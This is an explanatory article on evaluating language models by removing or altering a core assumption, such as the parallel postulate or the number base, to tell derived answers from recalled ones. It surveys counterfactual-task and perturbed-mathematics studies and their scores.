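# Removing a core assumption to test whether an AI model reorganises or patches its answer

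## What the test is and how it differs from rewording a question

One way to test how well an AI model understands a subject is to remove an assumption that much of the subject depends on and see what happens to its answers. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn patterns from huge collections of text and write text in reply to a prompt. Such a model can answer a textbook question correctly by deriving the answer from the premises, or by recalling it from the many near-copies of the question in its training text. Both methods give the same answer to the original question, but they should give different answers once a premise changes, because only the derived answer changes with the premises.

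The method has no settled name. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) use the term counterfactual tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, and Nakamura (2026) uses "premise-dependency tests" in *Interventional Grounding Audits*. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) uses "essential-rule deletion", and Park, Lim and Choi (2026) use support withdrawal in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* The designs differ in detail, and a literature search for only one of these terms will miss most of the other work.

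### The four steps

The tester first chooses a framework, which is a set of claims connected by inference, such as plane geometry or a tax code. The tester then picks a core assumption, a premise on which many of the framework's conclusions depend. A premise that supports only one or two conclusions is a poor choice, because the model can then answer correctly by changing a single sentence.

In the second step, the tester lists the dependent consequences, which are conclusions that should change or become undetermined when the assumption is removed, and the independent consequences, which should stay the same. In the third step, the tester removes or replaces the assumption, usually by stating the change in the prompt, and asks questions that cover both lists. In the fourth step, the tester scores the answers for each list separately. An answer is a patch if it acknowledges the change but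 keeps dependent consequences of the old assumption, and a reorganisation if it reworks the dependent consequences and keeps the independent ones.

Most of the labour goes into listing what should change and what should stay the same. Nakamura avoided it by using ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles that come with full proofs, so anyone can look up which step needs which premise. Everyday knowledge has no such proofs. Researchers in knowledge editing, who alter a fact inside a trained model instead of stating a new assumption in the prompt, face the same difficulty. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an edit that changes the US president from Biden to Trump. The First Lady must then change too, but the capital, currency and continent must not. Sorting a handful of facts this way is easy,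 but *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) notes that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts in a large store an edit should change.

Even in mathematics, testers need to take care when sorting conclusions into lists. A conclusion belongs on the dependent list if it no longer follows from the remaining premises, not merely because a familiar proof of it used the removed assumption. For example, a student can use coordinates to prove that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles. The coordinate formula for distance is a form of Pythagoras's theorem, which rests on Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, but Euclid's own proof that the base angles are equal doesn't use that assumption. A tester who relied on the coordinate proof would wrongly list the base-angle result as dependent and then mark good answers as bad.

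### Removal, replacement and contradiction

Removal deletes an assumption and leaves open whatever depended on it. Replacement substitutes a different assumption, so new answers follow. Testers often introduce a contradiction by accident, either by adding the new assumption without withdrawing the old one or by withdrawing the old one but leaving an equivalent statement elsewhere in the prompt.

Logicians have exact counterparts for all of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes three operations on a set *K* of beliefs that contains all its own logical consequences. Contraction, written *K* ÷ *p*, takes the sentence *p* out and leaves a part of *K* that no longer implies *p*. Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and takes nothing out, so if *K* already contains not-*p* the result is a contradiction. Revision, *K* \* *p*, adds *p* and also removes whatever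 has to go to keep the set consistent. A formula known as the Levi identity connects the three:

*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ not-*p*) + *p*

Replacing an assumption means removing it and then adding a new one. The standard theory also holds that a reasoner should give up as few beliefs as possible. This is the reason for keeping a list of independent consequences, and it is also why patching an empirical theory can sometimes be reasonable.

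After a removal, the model should keep what the remaining premises still prove and call the rest undetermined, without adding a substitute assumption of its own. After a replacement, it should derive a new answer wherever the new premise settles the question, rather than call it undetermined. When the premises conflict, the model should point out the conflict and ask which premise to drop. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so there is no correct list of downstream answers to score.

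The answer key for a removal also depends on a convention that the prompt should state. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* gives a small example in which rules about a character named Anne imply that she is nice. When the rule behind that conclusion is deleted, the key marks "Anne is nice" as false. This is correct only if anything the rules don't prove counts as false, as in many databases and logic puzzles. On an ordinary reading the answer is "unknown", and a model that gave this sound answer would be marked wrong.

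### An illustration: geometry without the parallel postulate

The following example is an illustration and not an experiment; no model produced the answers in it.

Euclid built plane geometry on five postulates. The fifth, the parallel postulate, has several equivalent forms. The most familiar is that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one line parallel to it. Mathematicians tried for about two thousand years to prove it from the other four. As *From geometry to geology* (2016) recounts, they could not have succeeded because the postulate is independent of the others, and around 1830 Bolyai and Lobachevsky each published a geometry in which it fails. It is an excellent core assumption to test with because a tester can remove it and keep the other four.

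Suppose first that the tester denies the parallel postulate. The remaining axioms guarantee at least one parallel, so denying "exactly one" means asserting "more than one", and the result is hyperbolic geometry. Several theorems then become false. The angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and Pythagoras's theorem fails. Two triangles with the same angles must also be the same size, so a triangle has no scaled copies. Rectangles do not exist either. The base angles of an isosceles triangle are still equal, because Euclid's proof doesn't use parallels.

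To get a number out of this, the tester also has to fix the curvature, which measures how far the plane departs from flatness and sets the scale of length. With curvature −1, a right triangle with legs *a* and *b* and hypotenuse *c* obeys

cosh *c* = cosh *a* × cosh *b*

where cosh *x*, the hyperbolic cosine, is (e^*x* + e^−*x*)/2. Take both legs equal to 1. Then cosh 1 is about 1.543, its square is about 2.381, and *c* is about 1.513. Euclid's answer is the square root of 2, about 1.414. The two acute angles come to about 32.9 degrees each, where Euclid has 45, and the angle sum is about 155.9 degrees. One small triangle therefore tests both lists: its acute angles shrink, yet they remain equal to each other, because the legs are equal.

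A patched answer would start with the correct statement that the angle sum is below 180 degrees, then give the hypotenuse as the square root of 2. This answer reads well, but the calculation uses Pythagoras's theorem, which is equivalent to the parallel postulate given the other axioms. It therefore relies on the assumption that was supposed to be removed.

Now suppose the tester deletes the postulate without replacing it. The Euclidean plane satisfies the remaining axioms, and so does every hyperbolic plane. The hypotenuse is 1.414 in the Euclidean plane, 1.513 at curvature −1 and about 1.671 at curvature −4, and it approaches 2 as the curvature grows more negative. The remaining axioms therefore don't determine the length. A very good reply would add that the length must be at least the square root of 2 and less than 2, and that the angle sum is at most 180 degrees. An answer of 1.414 is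 wrong, and so is 1.513, which assumes a replacement the tester never made.

### Two scores instead of one

The score's two parts are the share of dependent consequences that the model reworks correctly and the share of independent consequences that it keeps. Three invented models each answer eight questions about the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1. Model A patches, Model B reorganises, and Model C responds to the change by rejecting everything in Euclid.

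| Conclusion in Euclid's geometry | After the change | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A triangle's angles add up to 180° | less than 180° | right | right | right |
| Legs of 1 and 1 give a hypotenuse of √2 | about 1.513 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Triangles with equal angles can differ in size | they cannot | wrong | right | right |
| Rectangles exist | they do not | wrong | right | right |
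| An isosceles triangle has equal base angles | unchanged | right | right | wrong |
| Crossing lines make equal opposite angles | unchanged | right | right | wrong |
| The longer side faces the larger angle | unchanged | right | right | wrong |
| Two sides together are longer than the third | unchanged | right | right | wrong |
| **Dependent consequences reworked** | | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| **Independent consequences kept** | | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

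Model C looks close to Model B if only the first score is used, and Model A looks perfect if only the second is used. Averaging the two scores would not help much, because a model that ignored the change would score 0% and 100%, a model that reversed every yes-or-no answer would score 100% and 0%, and both would average 50%. Model C got three marks by denying everything and lost the fourth only because "not √2" is not a length, so some questions should have a definite new value as their answer.

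The nearest published precedent for this kind of scoring is *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026), a set of short logic problems whose stated aim is for a model to update exactly what an edit warrants and leave the rest alone. *DeltaLogic* measures inertia, the rate at which a model repeats its old answer when the answer should change, and over-flip, the rate at which it changes an answer that should stand. Both rates cover only questions the model got right before the edit, which excludes cases where it couldn't answer the original question. Low inertia is a little weaker than a high first score, since a model can abandon the old answer and still get the new one wrong.

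Dhanda also tracks how often a model answers "uncertain". This matters because one very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave that answer to every question after the edit. It got the removal problems right because "uncertain" happened to be the correct label there, and its over-flip rate was zero, so it would have scored highly on a test made up only of removals. Adding replacements, or independent consequences with a firm yes or no answer, reveals that the model gives the same answer every time.

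Real models can fail the way Model C does. Park and colleagues gave ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) a simple rule: choose the candidate who has priority, and if nobody has it, choose the one with the highest score. Every model chose the priority candidate correctly. The researchers then withdrew the priority. Where a different candidate had the highest score, the models gave the right new answer 93.1% of the time. Where the original candidate also had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, accuracy fell to 46.7%, a failure that a test with only a dependent list would have missed. Writing out a brief reason first raised accuracy in these cases to 74.5%. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, small by the standards of late 2026, so the result shows that the failure occurs but not how common it is in the leading systems.

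A model can also get a low first score because it didn't understand the new assumption. Wu and colleagues test for this with a comprehension check, an easy question asked separately from the main task. For addition in base 9, they ask which number comes after a given one.

### Surface edits and structural edits

Many tests that look similar make only surface edits, which change a question's wording, names or numbers but leave the solution method valid. For example, if a question asks for the hypotenuse of a Euclidean right triangle with legs of length 1, renaming the triangle or writing "one unit" for 1 leaves the answer as the square root of 2. Changing the legs to 3 and 4 changes the answer to 5, but Pythagoras's theorem still applies. After a structural edit, the original method or conclusion no longer holds. This edit can be just as short. If the question adds "in the hyperbolic plane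 of curvature −1", Pythagoras's theorem no longer gives the correct answer.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) is an example of the first kind. It takes school mathematics problems, either swaps the characters' names or reformats the numbers, so that "$5" becomes "5 dollars", and counts how often a model that solved the original fails on the variant, as models sometimes do. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues made both kinds of edit to the same 279 competition problems, keeping each edit as small as they could. The original method still works after a "simple" change but not after a "hard" one. When the researchers used the altered problems as search queries, a text-similarity search ranked the original at or near the top almost every time for both kinds. How different a question looks from the original is therefore a poor guide to which kind of edit it contains.

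A surface edit tests whether a model's success depends on one particular phrasing. A failure is informative because nothing of substance has changed, but a pass is much less so, because a model that applies a memorised method without checking whether it fits will also pass. A structural edit tests whether the answer changes with the premises. Software testers made a similar distinction before language models were in wide use, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied it to language software as "invariance" tests, where the output should stay the same, and "directional expectation" tests, where it should change in a stated way.

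Removing an assumption and rewording the question work best together. Nakamura's procedure replaces the key term in one premise of a logic puzzle with an invented word. As a paraphrase control, it separately rewords the premise without changing its content ("All X are Y" becomes "Every X is a Y"). If a step in the model's reasoning changes after the replacement but not after the rewording, it depends on that premise. If it changes both times, it may only be sensitive to wording, which a tester without the control would mistake for dependence on the premise.

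Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran both kinds of test on twelve models with 200 sentences built on one pattern, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Both halves of such a sentence can be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert them together, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. Paraphrasing the sentences did not make the models more willing to accept them. The researchers then kept the words but removed the assumption that the speaker vouches for them, by having her read the first half aloud from a worksheet. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned step by step and 40 when they did not, compared with 6 and 15 for an ordinary sentence in the same setting. Most of the models therefore kept their judgement when the wording changed and revised it when the assumption was removed. But some of them named Moore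 in more than 89% of their written reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were recalling rules about the paradox instead of working out what the speaker could believe. A model can pass both tests by recalling a rule that covers the changed case, and the same could happen in a test based on hyperbolic geometry, because whole textbooks cover the subject.

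## Familiar tasks with one convention changed

Wu and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of testing on large language models in 2023. They took eleven tasks that the models could already do to some degree and changed one convention in each, such as the number base in addition or the starting squares of chess pieces. The new conventions only had to be less common in text than the usual ones, so that a model relying on the usual ones would make mistakes. They did not have to be new. Base 9 is an old idea, and some programming languages already count list positions from 1 instead of 0.

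The study describes a task as a function *f* that takes an input *x* and a "world" *w* and returns the correct answer, *f*(*w*, *x*). The world is the set of conditions that people normally leave unstated, such as the number base in addition. The default world contains the conditions behind most written examples of the task. An altered world, which Wu and colleagues call a counterfactual world, changes at least one of them. The prompt states the task, the input and the world, and the tester compares the model's answer with *f*(*w*, *x*). A model that has learned the task in general should score about equally well in both worlds. All eleven changes in the study replace a default condition with a different one.

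This reasoning assumes that the model has understood the altered world, so each task has its own comprehension check. The check is a second task *g* that uses the same description of the world and has different correct answers in the two worlds.

### Adding in base 9

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. In the ones column, 7 + 2 is nine, which is written as 10 in base 9, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 is nine again, so we write another 0 and carry 1. The answer is 100. We can check this by converting to base 10, where 27 becomes 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 becomes 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written as 100 in base 9.

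Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 two-digit sums for each of the bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. Outside base 10, they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. This excludes 21 + 32, for example, which is 53 in both base 9 and base 10. A model that added in base 10 anyway would therefore score zero on these sums. In the comprehension check, half of the next-number questions require a carry (in base 9, 20 follows 18).

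GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, got every base-10 sum right but only 23.4% of the base-9 sums. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the base-9 score to 38.6%. GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, scoring 90% on the check, but it still got most of the sums wrong. The other three models, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of PaLM 2, stayed below 10% in base 9. They scored only 47.5% to 77% on the check, so some of their failures may come from not understanding the base.

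The gap grew with longer sums. On four-digit sums, GPT-4 scored 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues take the slow decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation, because a stored answer is no harder to recall when the numbers are longer. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the model can hardly have stored all the answers. A well-practised procedure that works only in base 10 would explain the scores equally well.

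### Programs that count from 1 and a rearranged chessboard

Python numbers the items in a list from 0. For the programming tasks, Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in lists and strings from 1. One of their prompts contains a function that adds up the even numbers at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on in a list. Given the list [4, 88], the function returns 88 in Python, where position 1 is the second item, and 4 in ThonPy, where it is the first. Subtracting 1 from every position does not always translate ThonPy into Python, because dictionaries, which look items up by a key, work the same way in both languages.

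GPT-4 correctly worked out what a program prints 73.5% of the time in Python and 24.8% in ThonPy, a version of Python that counts positions from 1 instead of 0. It scored 90.9% on a check of whether it understood that change, with questions such as which character is at position 4 of "qrstu" in ThonPy. GPT-3.5 scored only 25.9% on the same check, so its low score on the main task (10.6%) is much harder to interpret.

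The researchers also asked the models to write programs for HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short problems. On the 53 problems whose reference solution fails when positions start at 1 instead of 0, GPT-4's success rate on a single attempt fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. On all 164 it fell from 87.4% to 68.2%. Together, these figures imply that it fell from about 90% to about 81% on the other 111. The reference solutions to those 111 problems work under either convention, so GPT-4 also lost some correct answers that did not depend on the change.

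In the chess task, the knights and bishops swap starting squares, and the task is to determine whether a four-move opening is legal. After the swap, a knight can reach g3 but not f3 on the first move, the reverse of ordinary chess. Half the openings are legal only from the usual position and half only from the swapped one, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 scored 87.8% in ordinary chess and 53.6% after the swap, although it gave the new starting squares correctly every time.

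The table gives GPT-4's percentage scores on all eleven tasks. A range means the researchers tried several altered versions of a task. The scores come from step-by-step prompts for every task except writing programs, which the researchers tested only without such prompts.

| Task | Changed convention | Default world | Altered world | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
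| Working out what a program prints | positions start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing a program (53 problems) | positions start at 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 | same check as above |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | different word order | 76.0 | 66–70 | 95–100 |
| Logical deduction | premises that defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Placing objects in a room | compass directions swapped or rotated | 98.0 | 9–71 | 100 |
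| Drawing an object with code | object flipped or rotated | 86.0 | 47–52 | 87–99 |
| Fingering guitar chords | strings retuned | 42.5 | 10–26 | 100 |
| Recalling a note of a melody | different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging chess openings | knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | rule for one attribute inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

Step-by-step prompting helped in most cases but did not remove the gap, and it sometimes lowered scores. It raised GPT-4's score on the altered card game from 21% to 61%, but lowered its score on base-8 addition from 82.3% to 60.2%. In the room task, it raised the default score from 79% to 98% but lowered the score in four of the six altered worlds.

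The checks largely rule out the possibility that GPT-4 had not understood the new convention, but they do not show why it then gave wrong answers. It may have slipped back to the old convention partway through (a reversion), or it may have kept to the new one and made an ordinary mistake. Accuracy scores cannot separate these cases, so a tester would have to count how many of the wrong answers would be correct under the old convention.

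### How one adjusted step can be enough

Wu and colleagues chose changes that leave the general reasoning procedure intact and alter only which outputs go with which inputs. In base-9 addition, the columns, the order of work and the carried 1 are the same as in base 10, but carrying starts at nine instead of ten. The change affects every sum in the test, yet a model can get them all right by adjusting one step of a method it already has. A high score therefore shows that the model can run a familiar method with a different setting, but not that it would notice if the method stopped working. Testing that requires problems whose solution method itself must change.

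A model can even avoid working in the altered world by converting both numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the result back. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), which uses similar arithmetic questions, lists these conversions as the intermediate steps of base-8 addition. Wu and colleagues also worried about such shortcuts. They told models not to use built-in rotation commands in the drawing task, but found no good way to block a shortcut in the logic task. If a premise about dogs is changed to one about headphones, a model can change the word back and solve the original problem. They suspect this is one reason scores on the altered logic task stayed fairly high.

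### Whether the altered tasks are harder or rarer

The comparison also assumes that the task is equally hard in both worlds, and Wu and colleagues admit that they could not always arrange this. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. To find a note of a melody in an unusual key, a model might recall the melody in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues reply that a model could also store the melody as a pattern of intervals, so needing the extra step may itself be a sign that the model depends on the usual key.

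Performance also depends on how rare a convention is in the training text. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. In the room task, PaLM 2's score rose from 84% to 95% when north and south were swapped, which makes the vertical axis point upward, as it does in many plotting programs. The researchers could not inspect the training data, and they note that the gap might be larger for conventions absent from a model's training data. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) separates rarity from a change of rules by placing chess pieces at random, so that the positions are unlike those in real games but the rules stay the same. It still found that models lacked basic skills that human players keep in any position, such as identifying legal moves. Some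 of GPT-4's trouble with the rearranged board may therefore come from the unfamiliar position.

The best evidence on how hard these sums are for GPT-4 comes from giving it worked examples. With 16 of them in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base 8, which matched its accuracy in base 10. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained in bases 9, 11 and 16, but the improvement is just as important. It shows that GPT-4 was mostly able to do these sums but often failed to do them without help. The examples helped a lot, though, because they spelled out each column's addition in the new base. Wu and colleagues expect that people could also adapt given enough time, but they report no human scores.

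### Reasoning models on similar tasks

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, have narrowed the gap considerably. The best ones tested in 2025 nearly closed it on short programs, but a large gap remained on long ones. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models programs in a small version of C, together with formal rules for what each symbol does. The models had to work out the variables' final values. In one altered version, familiar symbols swap meanings, so that + subtracts and − adds. In another, symbols from a little-known ancient script replace the familiar ones and do the same jobs.

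The table shows the percentage of 162 short, human-written programs that some of the models got right under one of the study's two systems of rules.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to work step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 |

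The last column helps answer the objection about difficulty. A model has to consult the supplied rules in both altered versions, but only the swapped symbols have a familiar meaning that conflicts with them. This conflict lowered o3-mini's score far more than the need to follow new rules did. The comparison is imperfect, because a program with swapped symbols also performs a different calculation. Step-by-step prompting raised the score of Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model, from 29% to 75% with the usual meanings, but did not help at all with the swapped ones. In Thimmaiah and colleagues' own comprehension check, models matched formal rules to plain descriptions, and most scored close to 100%.

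The gap returned with longer programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with the usual meanings and 26% with the swapped ones. A model reading such a program must apply the new meanings many times, and a single lapse into the usual ones can make its answer wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so its score is a poor guide to their abilities. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave open models the easier task of predicting only a program's exit code. The models still relied on what they had learned in training, and did especially badly when keywords were swapped or replaced.

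Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, also tested number bases, but with longer numbers. They gave eight open-weight reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits. The base-7 addition prompt states the one step that has to change, which is to carry 1 when a column reaches 7. With 32 attempts at each problem, every model solved all the base-10 additions, but on average the models left 40% of the base-7 multiplications unsolved. The limit on answer length may have caused some of these failures, because the average base-7 multiplication answer used nearly three quarters of the allowed length.

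One success in 32 attempts is also weak evidence that a model can calculate reliably in an unusual base. The smallest model Liu and colleagues tested solved 98% of three-digit base-7 additions within 32 attempts, but only 8% on the first.

Other studies found models falling back on what they already knew. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the meanings of numbers and operators, generates new problems at test time, and reports that models revert to standard mathematics. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two small models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, scored 74.8% and 64.2% on ordinary problems, but 41.2% and 36.0% on problems whose rules contradict familiar facts.

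*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changes facts in a database instead of conventions and keeps the wording of the questions the same. GPT-5.4 Mini's score did not drop on questions that only required looking up one altered entry. It dropped by about 10 percentage points on questions at the next level of difficulty and by about 19 on the hardest, which required combining tables or reasoning through more steps.

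## Mathematics problems altered on the surface or in structure

The column method of addition still works in a different number base, but a small change to a mathematics problem can mean that the original method no longer works. Testers can also make a surface edit to the same problem and compare the two kinds of edit on similar material.

### New names, new numbers and irrelevant facts

Much of the work on surface edits starts from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with single-number answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates that keep the story but leave the names and numbers open, so a program can generate many versions and calculate the answer to each. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on every version.

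GSM-Symbolic also includes problems with added clauses that don't affect the answer. Suppose a baker sells 12 loaves on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. The total is 36, even if three of Monday's loaves were slightly burnt. A model that subtracts 3 has used a number just because it was in the problem. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports accuracy drops of more than 60% on GSM-Symbolic, but it gives a single figure for new values and added clauses together. New values test whether the model had memorised the answer, while irrelevant clauses test whether it can tell which facts matter.

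Small falls in score on such tests can be due to chance. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Its score then has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and two runs on the same unedited problems will differ by 5 points or more about 40% of the time. A fall of a few points after one change of names therefore proves little unless the tester repeats the test with many versions. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, for example if a template draws larger numbers than the original contained, so a lower score need not mean that the model had memorised anything.

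Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, avoid both problems by using very easy arithmetic and many repeats. Their puzzle tells the model how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself, so if she has two sisters, he has three. The researchers used only numbers up to 7 and gave GPT-4 each of four versions 60 times. It was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, a gap too large for chance to explain.

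Difficulty with family relationships or arithmetic can't explain the variation in scores either. The models did well on every version of the control questions, which keep the opening sentence but ask how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on the main puzzle, but their scores still varied a lot with the numbers. A tester who tried only one version could have concluded that GPT-4 always solves the puzzle or that it never does, depending on the version.

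### Answers that change with the wording

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited questions from well-known benchmarks without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos, spaces or quotation marks. Judges found that 99.8% of the edited questions they checked kept all the information needed for an answer. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, one of them mathematical, the worst of the typing and spacing edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy, but three of the most damaging edits still lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points,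 compared with 2.8 without such reasoning.

The researchers also split the variation in right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

A question adds nothing to the second part if a model gets it right or wrong in every wording, and adds the most if the model gets it right in half of them. The second part made up roughly half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues treat these shares as upper limits because they ran each prompt only once, and some answers might have changed even with the same wording.

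An average score can hide many changed answers. If a paraphrase turns 10 right answers out of 100 into wrong ones and 8 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy falls by only 2 points although 18 results have changed. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, therefore count changes in both directions:

*U* = 100 × (number of questions whose result changes) / (number of questions)

A result here means whether the model's answer is correct for that version of the question, so a model must change its answer when an edit changes the correct one. Otmakhova and colleagues found that natural changes of syntax and style disrupted models more than misspellings did, the opposite of the pattern in Brittlebench. The two studies differ in their tasks and scoring, and perhaps also in their paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that their paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, may have made some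 questions easier by standardising the language. The measured sensitivity to paraphrasing therefore depends partly on who or what writes the paraphrases.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) shows how a single score can mix up surface and structural edits. It takes problems that a model always solves and applies seven kinds of edit. It labels the model's success on a problem "robust" if the worst edit lowers accuracy by at most 10 points, and "spurious" if the worst edit lowers it by at least 25. Six of the edits keep the answer, but the seventh adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the right reply is that no solution exists. A model that fails because of a typo can therefore get the same label as one that handles the other edits but ignores the new premise.

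### One problem and its two variants

*MATH-Perturb* separates surface edits from structural ones. Huang and colleagues took the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems, and had 12 doctoral students write a simple and a hard variant of each problem. Both variants had to have a different answer from the original, so a model could not succeed by repeating a memorised answer.

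One original problem asks for the range of this function, meaning all the values that *y* can take:

*y* = (*x*² + 3*x* + 2) / (*x* + 1)

The numerator factors into (*x* + 1)(*x* + 2). Cancelling *x* + 1 leaves *y* = *x* + 2 for every *x* except −1, where the original formula would divide by zero. The simplified formula gives *y* = 1 only at *x* = −1, so the range is every number except 1.

The simple variant changes the denominator to *x* + 2. The other factor cancels, which leaves *y* = *x* + 1 for every *x* except −2, so the range is every number except −1. The answer has changed, but the method is still to factor, cancel and leave out one value.

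The hard variant puts *x* on the bottom. Nothing cancels any more, and dividing each term by *x* gives

*y* = *x* + 3 + 2/*x*

To find which values *y* can take, multiply by *x* and rearrange:

*x*² + (3 − *y*)*x* + 2 = 0

A value of *y* is in the range if this equation has a real solution for *x*, which requires (3 − *y*)² to be at least 8. So *y* must be at most 3 − 2√2, about 0.17, or at least 3 + 2√2, about 5.83. The range excludes the interval between these two values, whereas the original function's range excluded only one point. Yet each variant differs from the original by a single term in the denominator.

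GPT-4o rewrote the hard formula correctly, noted that *x* could not be 0, and answered that the range was every number except 0. Huang and colleagues present this as a model applying the old method where it no longer works. The example is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o seems to have confused *x* with *y* in all three versions, instead of carrying over a method that had worked. For the first two versions, their illustration gives the answers as every number except −1 and every number except −2, and GPT-4o answered the same, but these are the permitted values of *x*, not of *y*.

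Another example is clearer. Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the chance that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three neighbours, so the chance is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a particular order, and the second must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 choices succeed and the chance is 20/720, or 1/36.

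Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged the order, then reduced the new condition to "all three sat together" and answered 1/12. This is clearly a patch, but it wasn't the model's usual response. The model answered correctly in half of 20 attempts, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

### What the hard edits did to scores

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models. The table gives the percentage of the 279 problems that six of them solved.

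| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The simple edits lowered the best models' scores only slightly. In an earlier benchmark that put new numbers into MATH problems, scores had fallen by 58% to 80% of their original value, and Huang and colleagues take the difference as a sign of progress. Where simple edits did lower scores, most of the loss came from problems in MATH's public training set, so these edits are good at exposing memorisation of those problems. In an extreme case, the small mathematical model MetaMath-13B fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the training set but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the test set.

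The hard edits lowered every model's score, but the drop doesn't measure patching, because the researchers asked for variants that need harder mathematics. A model could fail one without being misled by the original. A fairer comparison would pair each hard variant with an unfamiliar, equally difficult problem that needs the same method. If models did worse on the variant, its resemblance to the original would be the likely cause.

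Without such pairs, the wrong answers are the best evidence. Huang and colleagues focused on problems where a model failed the hard variant but had solved at least one easier version, of which there were 56 for o1-mini and 113 for GPT-4o. In some cases the models assumed that the original condition still held, and in others they used the old technique without checking that it applied. After inspecting 20 errors by hand, they estimated that memorisation of this kind caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With 20 cases, an estimate of 40% is compatible with a true share from about 22% to 61%.

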